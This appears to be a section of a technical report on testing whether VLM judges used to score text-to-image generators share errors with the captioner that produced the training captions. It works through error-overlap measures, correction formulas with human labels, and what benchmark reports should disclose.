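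The specialist judge's agreement with people (Cohen's κ) was 72.0 out of 100. Only Qwen3-VL-32B did better, with 74.3. The VLMs' agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points when the researchers asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?" The specialist judge receives no questions, so wording can't affect it in this way.

The comparison somewhat favours the specialist judge, because Elfatairy and colleagues set its thresholds using 140 of the 600 images and limited the prompts to COCO objects and to properties that its components can check. The judge also isn't wholly separate from VLMs, because it names colours with SigLIP 2, and several VLMs contain a SigLIP image encoder.

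Another option is a recent VLM from a different developer. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that combine several reference images, replaced its Gemini 3 Pro judge with GPT-5.4. The same three generators ranked highest with both judges, while three others changed places. The scores can't show which judge was right about those three. Gemini had also written the checklists that both judges used.

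Specialist judges also cover less of what people ask for. GenEval's detector can count people but not the fingers on a hand. EPIC checks most requirements with current specialist models, and Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 review 1,000 of its decisions. GPT-5.6 confirmed 91.7% of the requirements that EPIC marked as satisfied. But EPIC recognised only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 judged satisfied, and only 36.7% of those involving actions or who does what to whom. For actions and relationships like these, people may be a developer's only accurate alternative to a VLM.

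## How can a judge's independence from the captioner be checked?

A judge can share the captioner's errors even if a different company built it, so a developer has to check for shared errors directly. The easiest check needs only a list of model names, while the most conclusive needs newly trained generators and thousands of human labels. Most developers will stop between these two, and each check leaves different possibilities open.

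### Record where each model comes from

The list should cover every model that influenced the training or the score: the captioner, the text encoder, any model that selected or scored training images, the question writer, and the judge. For each model, the list should give the exact version, the base model, the image encoder, and any other model whose output it was trained on.

Oh and colleagues come close to this for captions. They name the captioner, the model that split captions into claims, and both judges, so readers can see where these models overlap. *VLTest* (2026), which looks for combinations of image and wording that make VLMs fail, goes further by using a judge that shares no model family or image encoder with the eight VLMs under test. The researchers still warn that the judge and those VLMs may have seen the same public images during training.

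If the same model is both captioner and judge, the developer should assume shared errors until a test shows otherwise. Using different models is much weaker evidence that their errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of language models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read true-or-false verdicts from the models' internal states. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With another type, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models share a family helps very little in predicting how often both will accept the same false statement.

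### Compare errors on the same photographs

A more direct check gives captioner and judge the same real images, whose content people have already established. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with one question about each. The captioner misreads 100 and the judge 120. If their errors were unrelated, about 12 photographs would fool both (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.12). The test finds 60, five times as many:

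| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Captioner wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The correlation between the errors is

(0.060 − 0.012) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.49

The row for the captioner's errors matters most for a benchmark. The judge misreads 60% of the photographs that the captioner misreads, but an ordinary accuracy test would show only its 12% error rate across all the photographs. If a generator learned exactly the captioner's errors and made no others, the judge's false pass rate on its images would be about 60%.

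The same comparison would have caught the faulty judge in the cup example, even though that judge looked no worse than an unrelated one on the original photographs. A judge that is the same model as the captioner repeats all of the captioner's errors, while the unrelated judge repeats about a fifth of them.

Goel and colleagues start from a standard measure of this kind, called error consistency. It takes the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and adjusts it for chance:

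k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here the observed share is 0.90. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would both be right on 79.2% of the photographs and both wrong on 1.2%, so the expected share is 0.804. That gives k = 0.49, almost the same as the correlation. Without the adjustment, two accurate models look alike because both are usually right.

Error consistency has two weaknesses that Goel and colleagues set out to fix. It treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if the answers differ. It also ignores how sure the models are, so probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for the same answer can count as a complete disagreement. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model gives to each possible answer. For N questions with K options each:

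observed = (1/N) · Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option), summed over all questions and options

expected = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (K − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct answer. The final step is the same as for error consistency. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and the maximum is 1. If a developer has only the models' answers, each chosen answer gets a probability of 1. CAPA then equals error consistency for yes-or-no questions.

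With more answer options, the two figures can differ. Suppose the answer to each of the 1,000 questions is a number from one to four, and the captioner and judge give the same wrong number for 40 of the 60 photographs they both get wrong. The observed agreement falls to 0.88, the expected agreement is 0.796, and CAPA is 0.41. The lower figure is the better guide to inflation because different errors can still expose a mistake. If the captioner counts four cups as three, a generator may learn to draw four cups for "three cups", but a judge that counts four cups as five would still fail the picture.

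Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They measured CAPA between nine judges and 39 language models on multiple-choice questions. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between CAPA and the judge's scores for free-text answers was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that this does not establish cause, because nobody can make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. The equivalent test for images would check whether overlap on photographs predicts a judge's false pass rate on generated pictures.

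In a comparison of 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. A developer who switches to a stronger judge should therefore repeat the overlap test, since the new judge may make fewer errors overall but share more of them with the captioner.

Difficulty can still explain much of the overlap between one captioner and one judge. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs are crowded, and the captioner misreads 80 of these and the judge 90. On the other 800, they misread 20 and 30. If their errors were unrelated within each group, both would still misread about 37 of the same photographs, leaving 23 of the 60 shared errors to explain. A developer can test for the effect of difficulty by comparing errors within groups of similar difficulty, or by adding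 several judges from other families and counting how many of the captioner's errors each one repeats.

The test set also has to include enough of the content that the captioner and judge both miss. If they shared a complete blind spot covering only 1% of the photographs, the shared errors would rise from about 12 to about 20, and the correlation would be only 0.08. Scores on a benchmark with many prompts about that content could still be badly inflated. The photographs should therefore cover the same kinds of content as the benchmark's prompts, with enough of each kind to analyse separately.

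Finally, the captioner should be tested by writing captions, as it did for the training images. A VLM may answer "Is the cup on the left?" correctly and still write the wrong side in a long caption. The developer should check whether the caption states the fact correctly and count omissions separately from errors, because an omission does not teach the generator a wrong link between text and image.

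### Look for shared contradictions

Human labels are expensive, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without them. Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

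A model can accept the false claim in two ways. It can accept both claims (A), or it can accept the false one and reject the true one (F), which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. The rate at which two models both accept the false claim is therefore the sum of four parts:

P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

Only P(A₁, A₂), the rate at which both models accept both claims in a pair, can be counted without labels. Gorbett and colleagues call it the consistency floor because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower. In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The floor is 6%, and the shared errors in the other 4 pairs can't be detected without labels.

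A shared flip can't be detected from the answers alone, because they are the same as those of two models that are right. If both say that a mug is to the left of a laptop and not to the right, only someone who looks at the picture can tell whether they are correct. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal the error. Without labels, the only upper limit on the rate of shared errors is the rate at which the two models accept the same claim, which is far too high to be useful. In the text experiments, the median of this limit was 71% to 94%, depending on the dataset, while the actual rate of shared errors was 2% to 33%.

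How much the floor detects depends heavily on how the pairs are built. Gorbett and colleagues tested only text, but the cup example shows what might happen with images. The captioner describes every cup on a striped tablecloth as being on the left. Suppose the judge has the same fault.

- If each model answers "Is the cup on the left?" and "Is the cup on the right?" about one photograph, the answers for striped tablecloths are always "yes" and "no". They never conflict, so the floor is zero.
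- If each model answers "Is the cup on the left?" about a photograph and its mirror image, exactly one correct answer is "yes". With a striped tablecloth, both models say "yes" twice. This happens for all 200 such photographs, so the floor is 20% and includes every shared error.

Testing the captioner and judge on mirrored images would not reveal that both swap left and right in every picture, because their answers would change when the picture is mirrored, just as correct answers do. This is the kind of consistent error that a generator learns best from its training captions.

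A low floor therefore doesn't show that a judge is independent, especially if the judge rarely contradicts itself. In the text experiments, contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of the errors that pairs of models shared. Much of this came from the models' habit of answering "yes", and the range fell to 30% to 78% after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for it. The method also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false. This would happen if the mug stood directly in front of the laptop.

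Unlabelled scores can also help a developer choose which images people should check. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both models accepted and ranked them by how unsure the less certain model was. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. The method would still miss errors that both models make confidently. Images chosen this way also can't be used to estimate a false pass rate, because they aren't a random sample.

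### Rescore with another family and with specialised tools

Next, the developer can score the same images again with a judge from another model family, as several teams have done. For positions, counts and text, the developer can also use single-purpose tools.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, built an evaluator that combines both approaches. Their benchmark tests whether a generator can tell the viewer's left from an object's own left. If a man facing the viewer holds chopsticks in his left hand, they should appear on the right of the picture. The evaluator works as follows:

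1. The object detector OWL-ViT and the outlining tool SAM 3.1 find the objects in the prompt and check that there is the right number of each.
2. Depth Anything 3 estimates how far away they are.
3. The evaluator works out from these results whether the objects are placed correctly.
4. A VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, judges which way the people or objects face.

An image passes only if both the placement and the facing direction are right. Four annotators checked the results for 120 pairs of prompts. The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to calculate the pass rates:

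| Evaluator | Agreement with people | True pass rate (s) | False pass rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM judge alone | 65.0% | 80% | about 55% |
| OWL-ViT version, without SAM 3.1 | 79.6% | 72% | about 11% |
| Full evaluator | 87.1% | 87% | about 13% |

The specialised tools made a large difference. The VLM judge passed more than half of the wrong images, while the full evaluator passed about one in eight. But these rates may not hold for every generator. The figures imply that people accepted about 57% of the images in this check, whereas the evaluator passed only about 21% on average across the benchmark's 22 generators.

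The full evaluator is also not completely independent of VLM captioners, since a Qwen model still judges which way objects face and the benchmark includes several Qwen-Image generators. Gu and colleagues report placement and facing direction separately, so readers worried about this overlap can look at the placement scores alone. A VLM also influenced the choice of objects in the benchmark, because Gu and colleagues kept only those whose direction a VLM judge could confirm in test images. This makes scoring more reliable, but it may also remove the objects that VLMs misread.

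When a judge checks text in an image, a useful precaution is to withhold the expected wording. In a side experiment in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a VLM read the words in each picture without seeing the requested wording. On 60 hand-labelled images, it passed 95% of the correct ones, and 81% of the images it passed were correct. The VLM can still misread letters, but it can't answer "yes" just because the image contains text, as PaLI often did.

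Images on which the judges disagree are a good place to start looking for a blind spot. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a captioner and any number of judges could all make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 test questions on which three independently trained VLMs with different image encoders confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the visual evidence.

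Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bugaud estimates that the 17 VLMs in the study were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong because related models made the same mistake, even though the best single model was right. Having models vote within their own family first, then giving each family one vote, raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. This keeps a large family from outvoting the others, but it doesn't protect against errors that most families share.

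Even a VLM and an object detector can be wrong about the same image. In one of Bhatnagar's checks, a program went through up to eight images per prompt and stopped at the first one that both kinds of judge accepted. People rejected 8.4% of the images chosen this way, and about one in five for prompts about position.

Requiring both judges to pass an image reduces false passes but can make a comparison less accurate. In Bhatnagar's first comparison, this rule lowered the false pass rate to 11.0% for the images a VLM had picked and to 7.3% for the images from the generator trained with reinforcement learning (RL). But it passed only 77.9% of the correct picked images, compared with 87.4% of the correct RL images, because the detector also passed a smaller share of the correct picked images. Under this rule, the picked images scored 10.1 points below the RL images, almost twice the 5.5-point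 gap that people found.

### Measure the error rates with human labels

Only people checking the generated images can find out how many wrong images each judge passes. They should label images from every generator in the comparison, without knowing which generator made an image or what the judge decided.

The labelled images should include both passes and failures, but sampling these separately biases the estimates unless each group is weighted by its size. Suppose a judge passes 700 of a generator's 1,000 images. People label 100 of the passed images and find 90 correct, then label 100 of the failed ones and find 20 correct. Without weighting, f would be 11%, because the judge passed 10 of the 90 wrong images in the sample. With weighting, the 100 passed images represent 700 and the 100 failed ones represent 300. That gives 310 wrong images, of which the judge passed 70, so f is 23%. The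 same adjustment gives s = 91% and a prompt fidelity of 69%.

Once s and f are known, the score formula can be turned round to recover the fidelity a from any score S:

a = (S − f) / (s − f)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language models that judge text. Unlike some other methods, it remains valid when the labelled images and the new ones differ in fidelity, as long as s and f stay the same. A common alternative adds to the score the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's. That works if the labelled images are a random sample of those being scored, but it can mislead if a developer reuses the difference on an easier or harder set.

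That condition is hard to meet, because a shared blind spot changes f from one generator to another. In Bhatnagar's first comparison, the VLM judge passed 59 of the 214 wrong images from the two generators, so a developer who combines them gets a single rate of 27.6%.

| | Picked images | RL images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |
| Corrected with one f (27.6%) | 73.5% | 72.7% | +0.7 |
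| Corrected with separate f (34.7% and 18.8%) | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |

With a single f, the correction brings both scores closer to people's average but makes the wrong conclusion slightly stronger. It cannot reverse a ranking, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. Kim and colleagues likewise advise measuring the errors separately for each pair of model and judge.

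The separate correction matches people exactly here only because the same images supplied the rates. A fairer test is to apply the rates from the first comparison to the judge's scores in the repeat, which used newly drawn images. The corrected difference is then −1.3 points. That is better than the judge's own +3.5, but still far from people's −6.5. Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty explains why:

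Var(a) ≈ [S(1 − S)/n + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + a²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of images the judge scored, and of the labelled images, m₀ were wrong and m₁ were correct. Dividing by (s − f)² magnifies every error, most of all when the judge is little better than guessing at separating correct images from wrong ones. For this example, the 95% margin on the corrected difference is roughly ±11 points.

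People must find about 120 wrong images from each generator to have an 80% chance of telling a false pass rate of 0.35 from one of 0.19 at the 5% significance level. If the generators have fidelities of 70% and 76%, people must label about 400 images from the first and 500 from the second to find that many. If both had a fidelity of 95%, people would have to label about 2,400 images from each.

Wrong examples made by pairing a good picture of three cups with the prompt "four cups" may take less work to create, but they are not the generator's own mistakes. The judge might recognise them easily and still pass errors that came from the captions.

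Sometimes labels alone give a more precise estimate of fidelity than labels used to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of a fixed number of labels when the judge can score unlimited images. If the judge is equally reliable on correct and wrong images, the correction can be more precise only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. For Bhatnagar's first set of images, Lee and colleagues' general condition favours the correction for the RL generator and direct labelling for the picked images, where f was higher.

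Human labels also contain errors, which distort f most when the generator is good. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that uncorrected rates measure the judge's agreement with annotators rather than its accuracy. Suppose a judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, and people mislabel 5% of correct images and 5% of wrong ones. If half the images are correct, f appears to be 24%. If 90% are correct, it appears to be 44%, because nearly a third of the images that people label as wrong are actually correct, and the judge rightly passes most of them. Known human error rates make a correction possible, but only if people and the judge don't tend to err on the same images.

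Human labels can show that a judge favours one generator and by how much, but not why. The captions may be responsible, but so may the generator's style, how the images were selected, or a reward used in training.

### Train generators on two captioners' text

To isolate the captions, a developer can train two generators that are identical except for the captioner. Call the captioners' families A and B. Both captioners describe the same images, and two judges, one from each family, score both generators. People label the same pictures. The numbers below are invented and give the share of wrong images that each judge passes:

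| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on A's captions | 40% | 25% |
| Generator trained on B's captions | 25% | 20% |
| Difference | 15 points | 5 points |

Judge A is more lenient than judge B with both generators, which has nothing to do with the captions. The generator trained on A's captions also makes errors that both judges find harder to recognise. The family effect is what remains after removing both of these. Writing f(g, j) for the false pass rate of judge j on generator g:

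interaction = [f(A, A) − f(B, A)] − [f(A, B) − f(B, B)]

The interaction is 15 − 5 = 10 points. It would be zero, apart from chance, if neither judge treated its own family's generator differently. If both generators had a prompt fidelity of 70% and the judges recognised correct images equally well, an interaction of 10 points in f would change the scores by 3 points. The same calculation with s would show whether a judge recognises correct images more easily when they come from its own family's generator.

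Comparing the judges' scores without human labels can produce a false alarm, because differences in the generators' fidelity don't fully cancel out when the judges have different values of f. Suppose the generators' fidelities are 75% and 65%, and both judges have s = 0.95, but f is 0.20 for judge A and 0.40 for judge B. Judge A's scores put the generators 7.5 points apart, while judge B's put them 5.5 points apart because its higher f shrinks the gap. The interaction is therefore 2 points even though neither judge favours either generator. Comparing f directly avoids this problem but requires human labels.

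The interaction also can't show which judge is responsible. Judge A may overlook errors from A's captions, or judge B may overlook errors from B's. A judge unrelated to both families or a generator trained on human-corrected captions would help separate these possibilities.

The experiment needs several precautions, most of which follow from problems in earlier studies:

- The two sets of captions should have similar lengths and cover the same kinds of content, because longer captions can improve a generator by themselves.
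- Both generators should have the same text encoder, preferably one unrelated to either family.
- The test prompts and the judges' questions should come from people or templates, so that neither captioner's wording has an advantage.
- Each generator should be trained more than once, since the colours that Zheng and colleagues' generators favoured differed from run to run.
- The captioners should first take the photograph test, to confirm that they have different faults. If A and B misread the same images, the interaction will be near zero however much those shared errors inflate the scores.

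A large laboratory can afford the labelling. If the two judges disagree on 30% of the wrong images, detecting a 10-point interaction with 80% probability takes about 450 wrong images from each generator. At 70% fidelity, people would have to label about 1,500 images from each generator to find that many, or somewhat more to allow for differences between training runs. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 annotations for their audit of GenEval.

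Some of the training text already exists. Oh and colleagues captioned about 11.5 million images from the public collection CC12M with a Qwen model, and they list another public set of captions for the same collection, written by LLaVA-NeXT. The LLaVA-NeXT captions are much shorter, so a developer would have to cut the Qwen captions to a similar length. The comparison would also test only these two captioners, so finding a family effect for them would not establish one for Gemini or GPT models.

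### What a benchmark report should disclose

Few readers of a benchmark can retrain a generator, but a report can give them enough information to judge the risk:

- the exact version of the captioner, text encoder, question writer and judge, with the base model and image encoder of each where known
- any model that selected the images or supplied a reward in training
- the judge's instructions and pass mark, and its verdict on every image, along with the images themselves
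- scores for each kind of content, such as counting and position, as well as the average
- s and f for each generator, with the number of labelled images and the uncertainty
- the corrected score next to the original one, and the scores from at least one judge of another family

Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish verdicts on individual items. With two judges' verdicts on the same images and some human labels, anyone can calculate how often both judges pass the same wrong image, which they couldn't do from average scores alone.

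Developers who want to keep their captioner secret can still run the photograph test themselves. They could publish the photographs, the judge's answers, and the four counts in the table of shared errors for each kind of content. Outsiders could then check the judge's results, but they would have to trust the developer about the captioner's.
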